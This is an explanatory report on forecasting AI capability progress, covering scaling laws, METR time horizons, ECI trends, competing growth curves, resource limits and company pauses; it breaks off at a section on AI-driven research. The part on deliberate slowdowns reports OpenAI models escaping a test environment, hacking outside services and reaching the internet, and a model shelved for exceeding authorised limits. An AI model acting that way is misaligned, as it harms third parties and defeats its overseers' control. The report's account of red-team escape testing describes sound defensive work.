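Sparse attention patterns may be hard to learn because a nearly correct one can be no better than guessing. In one artificial task, the model saw 16 random binary digits and had to say whether a particular three of them contained an odd number of ones. Attending to only two of the three doesn't improve the model's accuracy, so training gives it little indication that it is close. There are 560 ways to choose three digits out of 16, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32. With 32 digits, the models almost never learned the task within 10,000 steps unless the answer depended on one digit or on all of them. When Baherwani and colleagues steered the attention heads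 towards the right positions in the 16-digit version, the models learned it almost immediately.

The language tasks in this study are elementary, and every model had fewer than a billion parameters. It is still unknown whether the same mechanism governs complex skills in much larger models.

### How small jumps add up to a smooth curve

If skills arrive abruptly, the smoothness of scaling laws needs an explanation. Michaud and colleagues proposed one that treats a model's knowledge as a long list of separate skills, which they called quanta. In their account, a model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most useful skills first. They also assumed that the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(-(α+1)), so a few skills are needed constantly and many only rarely.

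Suppose each new skill removes the same amount of error wherever it applies. After a model has learned n skills, the avoidable error that remains is proportional to the total frequency of all the others:

Σ k^(-(α+1)) for k > n ≈ n^(-α)/α

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, is proportional to the number of parameters, N, and the avoidable loss falls in proportion to N^(-α). This is the scaling law. The curve looks smooth even though the model learns each skill suddenly, because each skill makes up only a small part of the total.

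Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks to check this. They set α = 0.4, so the hundredth subtask came up about 630 times less often than the first. The error on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped at a different point, while the average error followed a smooth power law. In real text, only a few tokens became predictable all at once at a certain model size. Most improved at several sizes, perhaps because predicting them draws on several skills.

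According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory also usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps, and a rival model in which skills follow one another like dominoes seems to fit published results better. Researchers still use the original idea. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a scaling law for limited data, on the reasoning that rereading the same text adds no new rare skills.

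In principle, a forecaster could use this theory to predict when models will learn a skill, based on how often the skill is needed in the training data. But nobody has a list of skills and their frequencies in real text, and a useful ability may require several skills, in which case it would appear only after a model had learned all of them.

### What can be forecast

Average loss is the safest measure to forecast if developers keep the same training method and do not go far beyond the sizes already tested. Aggregate scores should also be fairly predictable when they combine many tests whose jumps come at different times, but this is an inference from how averages behave, and it can fail. MMLU averages 57 subjects, yet Wei and colleagues found that models of up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion did much better. Every question used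 the same multiple-choice format, so a model that had not mastered it would fail in all the subjects at once. An index that combines different kinds of benchmark, such as the ECI, is less likely to jump because of a single shared obstacle.

Nobody can yet reliably predict when a particular skill will appear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concluded that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. It added that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are and cannot yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to foresee. In the report's example, models improved sharply at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. A change in how people use a model can therefore cause a jump that can't be predicted from model size alone. Developers later trained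 reasoning models to work step by step.

Forecasters can still narrow the uncertainty. Scoring partial answers and using larger tests can reveal progress that scoring only exact matches hides. Training several small models with different seeds gives a rough probability of success instead of a single yes or no. Fine-tuning (extra training on one task) may give earlier warning. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which it brought out an emergent skill in smaller models.

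A score near zero is weak evidence that the next model will also fail. In the 20-token example, halving the error rate per token twice raises the share of correct answers from 1% to 36%.

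## Has AI progress since 2023 been steady, slowing or speeding up?

Averages over many tasks are easier to forecast than single skills, and they are also the best way to detect a change of pace. The two main public averages are METR's 50% time horizon and the ECI. Both have risen faster since 2024 than before, and neither has plateaued.

| Date | Model | 50% time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
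| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 126 |
| December 2024 | o1 | – | 142 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | – |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 150 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 53 minutes | – |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | just under 12 hours | – |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 167 |
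| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 174 |

METR revised its series twice in early 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January, used a larger set of tasks, and a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The horizons given here for GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 predate that correction. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, then fell to 4 hours 53 minutes, but these changes were much smaller than its margin of error. In the January data, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days over the whole period since 2019.

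METR can no longer reliably estimate the time horizons of the newest models, because they fail too few of its tasks. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable and that its longest task takes a person about 30 hours. The time horizon therefore cannot show whether progress sped up or slowed after April 2026.

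The ECI has more room to measure stronger models, because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks. The best score rose by about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and o1, and by about 14 a year between o1 and GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, then reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which was above the trend for reasoning models before Astra. The record rose by seven points in the two months after Astra, while a rate of 14 points a year would have added about two. The extra five points equal about four months of progress at that earlier rate. The newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon matched the score, so it is probably not a quirk of one model. But two models released so close together are too little evidence to tell whether this is a small jump or the start of a faster trend.

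### Which curve predicts best?

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had sped up by comparing how well eight curves predicted scores not used to fit them. In the formulas below, t is time in years and the other letters are numbers fitted to the data.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, a new pace, or both |
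| Line with an optional break | One or two straight segments | A constant pace or one change |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | A very gradual speeding up |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A pace that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A pace that keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | A pace that rises by the same percentage each year |
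| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ - t) | Infinite capability at the date t₀ |

For the ECI, the test began with models released up to June 2024. The team fitted each curve to those models' scores, measured its error in predicting scores over the following six months, then added the next model and repeated the process. They ran the same test on the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, which tests how well models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. Because the time horizon was on a log scale, a single straight line meant a constant doubling time, and an exponential meant a doubling time that kept shrinking.

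Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index clearly sped up compared with a single line from 2023. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on all three. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the test is much stronger evidence that progress accelerated than it is for any particular growth rate.

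The split was made in hindsight, since nobody in mid-2024 would have known to draw a second line. The label is also imprecise, because over the same few months developers began to use both more computation when a model answers and more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. The three measures also overlap. Todd's best guess is that mathematics drives much of the ECI's movement at the top end, so the ECI and the mathematics index partly measure the same gains.

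WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted its results best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not been training models for that kind of work. But it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of slope would be hard to detect.

Epoch AI cautions that the three accelerating measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics. A computer can check the answers in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and AI companies have deliberately worked on them. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers can't be checked quickly. WeirdML is a partial exception to this pattern, because its answers are also easy to check but it is not among the three. The acceleration seems to depend on whether developers trained for the task, which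 is easier when the answers can be checked.

### The case for an S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve, which was not among Epoch AI's eight candidates, to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. They concluded that a plateau was about as plausible as continued exponential growth, and presented this as a competing hypothesis, not a forecast.

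They also proposed a model with two parts:

h(t) = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t))

Here h is the time horizon, b is the quality of the base model (the model before any training in reasoning), and r is the quality of that reasoning training, which is zero for models without it. The two γ's are weights, and b and r each follow an S-curve. In this version the base models passed their inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

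The two parts multiply, which makes a series of S-curves look like one exponential. At first, each part multiplies the total by a roughly constant factor every month. When one levels off, growth slows unless a new part has replaced it. Telecommunications improved in this way. On this view, AI progress continues only if somebody finds another improvement as large as reasoning, and Ge and colleagues accepted that METR's data cannot settle whether anyone will.

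Later results have already ruled out the single S-curve. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a time horizon of 214 minutes on METR's revised scale, which would put the ceiling at roughly seven hours. Mythos Preview's horizon is 16 hours or more, far above that ceiling. Opus 4.6 alone would not be decisive, because its horizon is close to the ceiling when the publicly available tasks are excluded.

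The two-part model is harder to test, because METR's tasks became too easy just before the two forecasts diverge. The ECI can be used to check it indirectly. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, reports a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five ECI points. An S-curve can at most double after its inflection point, so if the base models had little room left to improve, the record ECI score should have risen by about five points after June 2026 and then stopped. It rose by seven between September and November alone. The rule comes from models within METR's range and may not hold so far above it. A plateau that starts in 2027 remains possible, but there is no sign of one that began in mid-2026.

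The curves disagree partly because the teams measured error differently. Ge and colleagues fitted their single S-curve to minutes, while METR fitted its line to the logarithm of minutes. In minutes, putting GPT-4's horizon at 7 instead of 3.5 gives a squared error of about 12, while missing a two-hour horizon by ten minutes gives a squared error of 100. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the latest few models, while a logarithmic fit gives every doubling the same weight. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledged that this comparison is unfair. They also measured both errors on the data used for fitting, whereas Epoch AI tested its curves on later data.

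### Base models stalled and then improved quickly

Ge and colleagues assumed that base models had nearly stopped improving and that reasoning had become the main source of progress. Figures from OpenAI support this assumption up to late 2025 but contradict it afterwards.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models on the company's internal code. Log-perplexity is the average loss per token, which is the quantity that scaling laws describe. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the latest models below 0.8. At these scores, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37% and GPT-4 about 40%, while a model scoring 0.76 would give it about 47%.

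Loss has not fallen steadily from one GPT model to the next. Zvi pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2. OpenAI describes a steep acceleration in 2026 and attributes it mainly to long-running research and investment in computation, with a smaller contribution from automated research.

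The ECI rose by more than 20 points while base models' perplexity was flat. Perplexity doesn't measure these gains, because a chain of reasoning steps makes a model far more capable without improving its base model's predictions. The steady rise in the ECI therefore seems to come from different sources at different times, which roughly fits the two-part model. The mistake was to treat the stall in base models as permanent. If base models and reasoning training are now improving together, that could also explain why the latest ECI scores are above trend, though nobody has yet separated the two contributions.

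The flat stretch may be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Zvi was unsure whether the figures correct for this. Longer tokens raise the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well, so an uncorrected change would hide some real progress. The researcher Toby Ord suspected the whole shape might come from the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it had little unseen data to test on. Predicting internal code also tests only a narrow part of what models can do.

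Equal falls in perplexity don't always mean equal gains in ability, either. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. OpenAI expects progress to look slower as models approach that limit, while each small improvement brings a larger gain in ability. So a steepening curve is stronger evidence that progress is speeding up than a flattening curve would be that it has stalled.

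### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview looked like a jump when Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. It scored roughly eight points higher than Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which adds internal benchmarks. At the earlier pace, that gain would have taken about six months, so the model arrived around four months early. A four-month jump is noticeable in a near-term forecast, but it is far smaller than the ten-year minimum for jumps in AI Impacts' historical counts.

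Anthropic also estimated how much the slope had changed, and the result depended on where the new line began. If it began at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, and if it began at Opus 4.6, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The higher estimate depends almost entirely on one model, because an unexpected gain of five points adds 30 points to the annual rate if the new line covers two months, but only about 14 if it covers four and a half.

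Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the earlier trend. This is evidence against a general acceleration at Anthropic in April, although the two models differ in more than their announcement dates. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, so Todd inferred that it was about five times as large. He thought there were two most likely explanations for Mythos Preview being above the trend. One was an unusually large training run, and the other was chance or Anthropic catching up with its rivals. A company can achieve a gain sooner by training a much larger model, but it cannot make its models five times larger every two months.

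Outside analysts estimated that Mythos Preview was on trend on Epoch AI's public index. The estimate was Anthropic's scores converted to Epoch AI's scale, as a commenter explained on Todd's essay, which had treated the two indices as conflicting. The two readings are compatible because Anthropic's trend line includes only its own models, while the public trend follows the best model from any company. Anthropic had been behind, so a new model could be well above the company's own trend line and still only level with the industry's.

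Todd said in advance that if the model was as far ahead as Anthropic's index implied, its 80% time horizon should be about six hours. In METR's chart, as Naam reproduces it, the horizon is four hours, which is less than predicted but still about four times Todd's figure for Opus 4.6.

The smaller of Anthropic's two slope estimates has held up better. It implies a pace 1.86 times as fast as before. Later in the year, METR examined the company's internal data and estimated that its index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. A forecaster who extended the two-month slope in April would have expected more than twice as much progress.

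### Mathematics

Change looked most abrupt in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's benchmark of unpublished, research-level problems. When the tier appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

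The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and reduced this tier from 50 problems to 43. Faulty problems may have lowered the early scores slightly, but they cannot account for a difference of more than 90 points. The limits of a percentage scale explain more of the apparent suddenness than the faulty problems do. Under the logistic formula, a steady rise in ability between the two dates would have given a score of about 59% at the halfway point. The two scores therefore show that progress was very fast, but not whether it came in a jump.

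Unsolved problems are a stricter test, because a nearly complete proof does not count. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when it moved to a base model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Pachocki says that solutions then began to arrive one after another, and that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. His account fits the evidence on emergent abilities, but it is a developer's recollection, not a controlled comparison.

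The best-documented result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in the claim, which came in the week of its stock market debut, but outside groups checked the proof. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the next day in a joint statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran several independent checking programs on the proof. Such programs can only confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file,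 so the organisations also confirmed that this statement was the Riemann Hypothesis and not an easier one. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a separate check, described in unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). He found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms and no other unproved assumptions.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, describes the proof as formally verified and expects that understanding it will be arduous (*Millennium Prize Problems Update*, 2026). The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Zvi reported that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines. The shorter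 version should help human readers.

OpenAI's claimed proof from September for another of the institute's prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, has weaker support. Head Topics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the proof appeared correct to mathematicians, but that they had not fully vetted it by 20 November.

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. That is a lot to conclude from one problem. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The proof shows what a mathematician and an AI system can achieve together, but it gives little evidence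 of how often they would succeed on other problems.

It is also poor evidence of how suddenly the ability arrived. There had been at least one partial success three months earlier, in August, when Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had improved a long-standing result related to the hypothesis. Nobody has published a record of how close earlier models came. Because a computer can check a Lean proof line by line, mathematics is also the kind of field in which Epoch AI warned that progress might be unusually fast.

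### Slower progress on real work

The strongest evidence against a general acceleration comes from inside AI companies. In November 2026, Naam compared forecasts based on benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their staff gave to AI systems. With an 80% success rate, the systems could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on ECI scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025, had projected tasks more than a hundred times as long.

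A large part of this gap comes from whose time is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to the material, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. Even after adjusting for the full factor of ten, the benchmark estimates would still be three to four times too long. That factor is also uncertain, because when METR compared contractors with regular maintainers, some ratios were above ten and others below.

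An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to the share of tasks that no one could complete. In METR's data, it is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. If 10% of requests were impossible, regardless of length, it would drop to about an eleventh of the same system's 50% horizon on ordinary tasks, and if 15% were impossible, to a twenty-fifth. Naam raised OpenAI's reported figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools, and found that the uncertainty did not much change his conclusions. But a small error in the share of impossible requests would still change the 16-minute figure considerably.

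Naam's claim about growth matters more for forecasting. He found that the gap between benchmarks and real work was widening, whereas a constant gap would only delay a forecast by a fixed number of doublings. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than an extension of METR's trend predicted. Differences in whose time is measured cannot explain the slower growth unless they also changed during those months.

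Four months is a short period, and the tasks may have changed along with the models. Researchers who trust a better model tend to give it vaguer and harder work, which would hold down the success rate at any given task length, whereas benchmark tasks stay the same. Progress on METR's messier tasks was no slower, but even those were tidier than most research. If OpenAI's internal horizon keeps lagging over a longer period, the public series will have overstated how fast AI is improving at research, even if they are accurate for self-contained tasks.

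## What could make AI progress stall?

None of the public averages has plateaued, but progress depends on inputs that cannot keep growing at their recent pace. A forecast that extends the trend assumes either that text, computation, electricity and money will not run short during the forecast period, or that better methods will make up for any shortage.

### Text and model size

Pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, requires a huge amount of text, and larger models need more of it to benefit from their size. But the supply of human writing is limited, and training on the same text again adds no new rare skills. In late 2024, Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* quoted Scott Stevenson, head of the legal software firm Spellbook, as saying that developers who relied on language data alone were bound to hit a wall.

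Even with enough text to train on, each extra dollar spent on computing improves a model less. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, estimated that raising the computing budget for a code-writing model from $10 million to $100 million would increase the share of working programs from about 65% to 75%. A billion dollars would give about 80%, and a trillion only 90%. The returns look better as a share of the remaining failures. The first tenfold increase removes 29% of them, the next 20%, and each of the last three about 21%, though every step costs ten times as much as the one before. CSET also noted that the record pass rates were already above these figures because people had found better ways to use existing models, so its estimates show the effect of spending more only if methods don't improve.

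OpenAI's loss figures for its base models are the best current evidence on whether a shortage of text or falling returns is slowing progress. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. If either limit had taken effect, the loss should have fallen more slowly in the later period. However, that period covers less than a year at one company, and OpenAI credits research as well as computation, so the figures do not show that scale alone has started to produce larger gains again.

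### Two claims that AI had hit a wall

In November 2024 the idea spread that more data and computation were no longer improving language models much. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, told reporters that expecting language models to become AGI through continued scaling was "just a fantasy". Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, thought the "bigger is better" approach had reached its limit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "There is no wall" without elaborating. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the rate of improvement pointed to AGI by 2026 or 2027.

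Claims that progress had stalled returned in August 2025, when many users found GPT-5 a smaller advance than they had expected. Marcus was again among the critics. Measured progress had not stopped, however. The best ECI score rose by 8 points in the eight months between o1 and GPT-5, slightly faster than between GPT-4 and o1. GPT-5's time horizon was about three and a half times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released six months earlier. Some of the disappointment probably came from the release schedule, since o1 had already delivered 16 of the 24 ECI points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

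The flat stretch in OpenAI's loss figures suggests that the critics were largely right about base models. The figures could have flattened because much larger models stopped yielding worthwhile improvements or because OpenAI stopped releasing them. In either case, size was no longer the main source of progress. But the critics were wrong to infer that AI as a whole would stop improving.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus replied that his "wall" had always meant the limits of pure scaling. He thought many recent gains came from symbolic tools, such as programs that run a model's code or check its answers. That explanation fits 2025 better than 2026. Log-perplexity measures a base model's predictions without any tools, so tools cannot explain why it has fallen so rapidly. Marcus also objected that a 50% success rate is a low bar. He is right that it is a poor measure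 of reliability, but horizons at 80% success have been rising too.

### Reinforcement learning as a one-off gain

If reasoning training has replaced model size as the source of progress, its gains may also run out. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 essay on LessWrong, argued that progress had sped up because companies were moving computation into reinforcement learning. Companies could expand that training much faster than their total computing budget while it used a tiny part of the budget, but they can't once it takes up a large part.

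Suppose a company's whole computing budget grows fourfold a year, and its computation for reinforcement learning grows 16-fold from a starting share of 1%.

| Year | Reinforcement learning | Whole budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 | 16 | 400 | 4% |
| 2 | 256 | 1,600 | 16% |
| 3 | 4,096 | 6,400 | 64% |
| 4 | at most 25,600 | 25,600 | at most 100% |

After the fourth year, the computation used for reinforcement learning can grow only fourfold a year, like everything else. If each doubling of this computation adds the same amount of ability, the pace of progress then halves, because the computation doubles twice a year instead of four times (a 16-fold increase). The essay predicted a slowdown of that size, with time horizons again doubling every seven months instead of every three and a half.

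The gains already made would remain. After two years at the faster rate, horizons are about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been, a gain equal to roughly two years of progress at the older rate. On this argument, the speed-up of 2024 and 2025 was a jump spread over two years rather than a lasting acceleration. The essay adds that the same conclusion would hold if, as Toby Ord argues, recent gains came mainly from using more computation when models answer.

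The author's best guess was that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. One commenter thought the slowdown had already begun, because 80% horizons after OpenAI's o3 model seemed to be growing at their earlier, slower rate again. Mythos Preview then reached four times the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 in two months, a gain that would have taken 14 months at the earlier rate, but one model isn't enough evidence to show whether progress is slowing.

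Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found progress at Anthropic has been about twice as fast since October 2025 as in a comparison period that began in March 2024, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. This finding is harder to reconcile with a slowdown. Reinforcement learning was supposedly providing its temporary boost during the comparison period, so if that boost had faded and nothing had replaced it, progress since October 2025 would have been slower than before. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up.

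The forecast of an overall slowdown has therefore been wrong so far, although a slowdown could still come in 2027. The reasoning behind the forecast may still be sound. Base models began to improve quickly at about the time when gains from reinforcement learning should have been shrinking, so faster progress from pretraining could be hiding those smaller gains.

### Money, chips and power

According to *METR Time Horizons*, computation for AI has grown three- to fourfold a year, largely because companies have bought more chips. The essay predicts that this growth will slow after 2030, when sustaining it would cost trillions of dollars.

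Money and electricity could both limit the growth of the computing power used for AI. In late 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI was raising $6 billion to buy 100,000 Nvidia chips. If its computing power then grew 3.5-fold a year for five years, it would increase about 525-fold. Even if each chip became ten times as powerful in that time and cost the same, the company would need over 5 million of them, for about $315 billion. Another year of growth at that rate, without better chips, would raise the cost to over $1 trillion. If each chip used one kilowatt, 5 million would draw 5 gigawatts, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. Companies can order chips much faster than anyone can build power stations and transmission lines, so a shortage of electricity could hold back even a company that can afford the chips.

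These calculations assume that progress needs computation to keep growing at the old rate. The gains from reinforcement learning came without any faster growth in computing costs, which suggests that a new method can replace some of the spending. Much of the current acceleration also seems to come from using computation more efficiently, according to a comment quoted by Zvi. If spending does level off, chips and methods will still improve, so progress will probably slow rather than stop. Some people inside AI companies therefore think AGI is most likely to arrive either during the present build-up or many years after it.

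Investors could end the build-up earlier. In 2024, Leicht pointed out that frontier AI had made no substantial profit while its need for capital kept rising, and he thought funders might pull back if profitable uses did not appear soon. So far they have put in more money. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that autumn, and Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Even that would pay for only about a quarter of the chips in the calculation above. A successful share sale also reflects investors' expectations of what the spending will earn, which may prove wrong and can change in less time than it takes to build a power station.

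### Slowing down on purpose

AI companies can also hold back progress deliberately, and in 2026 they began to. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks (Fortune, 2026) and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

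In September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. By late November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had matched the record ECI score.

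Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks in the summer. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, "from November to January" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). It did so to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

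These pauses are short. At the trend rate of 14 ECI points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continued, and the public record tracks the best model from any company, so a delay at one company may not show up. Outsiders also can't verify the dates. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter essay, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October, and that it kept shipping products. The author still believes that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Any effect on capability would appear only in models released in 2027.

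A longer slowdown would need rivals to act together. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that stops alone soon falls behind. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for a deliberate slowdown. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

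The company heads have since made more specific proposals. Amodei wants Congress to consider making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Pachocki's post for OpenAI on perplexity suggests basing such limits on perplexity and other measures, with developers agreeing not to go beyond them until they can monitor AI behaviour better. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the 2026 pace, log-perplexity would fall to that range from 0.76, the level of the mathematical results, in five to six months. A limit in that range could therefore halt the largest training runs within the period of a near-term forecast.

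In early December 2026, no such limit was in force. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026) notes that companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but eleven weeks after Amodei's first call there were "no new laws, no real enforcement". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford the fixed costs of such rules and small ones can't. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as further obstacles.

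Amodei rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would still object if every relevant party took part. Much of the disagreement depends on the answer, since the fear of falling behind is an argument against one party stopping alone. Delays of weeks or a few months are now an ordinary possibility, but a deliberate plateau lasting years would require laws or agreements that do not exist.

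### What a lull would change

Leicht expected any plateau in AI to be temporary, because cheaper computation and better algorithms would eventually make investment attractive again. He still thought it would be dangerous. With little visible progress, politicians would lose interest in regulation, and industry would press them to remove rules to restart growth. People who had warned of rapid progress would seem to have been wrong, so others would take their next warning less seriously.

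During a plateau, chips still get cheaper, energy supply grows and more people train in the field. When a new method arrives, developers can use all of this at once, and Leicht warned that progress could then be explosive. He asked readers to imagine language models arriving in a world where computation was 100 times as cost-efficient. The risk depends on how long the plateau lasts. If computation per dollar doubles every two years, it would grow only fourfold in a four-year plateau, which equals about one year of the recent growth in computation for AI. A hundredfold gain would take about 13 years, which is within the range of plateaus in other technologies. Those averaged 21 years.

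Others see a slower period as an opportunity. Altman said in July that developers might have to slow down to allow "enough time for society to harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He meant a slowdown that companies choose and announce, while Leicht described one that surprises everyone and looks permanent. People are more likely to prepare if they expect progress to resume. Even then, they can waste the time. Adler complained that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls after the summer's pauses.

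Fast progress does not guarantee that lawmakers will pay attention either, as was clear in the months after Amodei's first essay. Leicht advised giving regulators the staff, expertise and access to follow the field themselves, and no longer basing the case for regulation on predictions of steady progress, which a plateau would discredit.

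## Could AI that does AI research cause a jump?

AI companies already use their models to help develop the next ones. If better models speed up this research, and faster research produces better models sooner, progress could accelerate without extra chips or staff. This feedback loop is the main possible reason to expect a large jump just as AI reaches human ability, since the history of other technologies gave no reason to expect one.

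### The argument for an explosion

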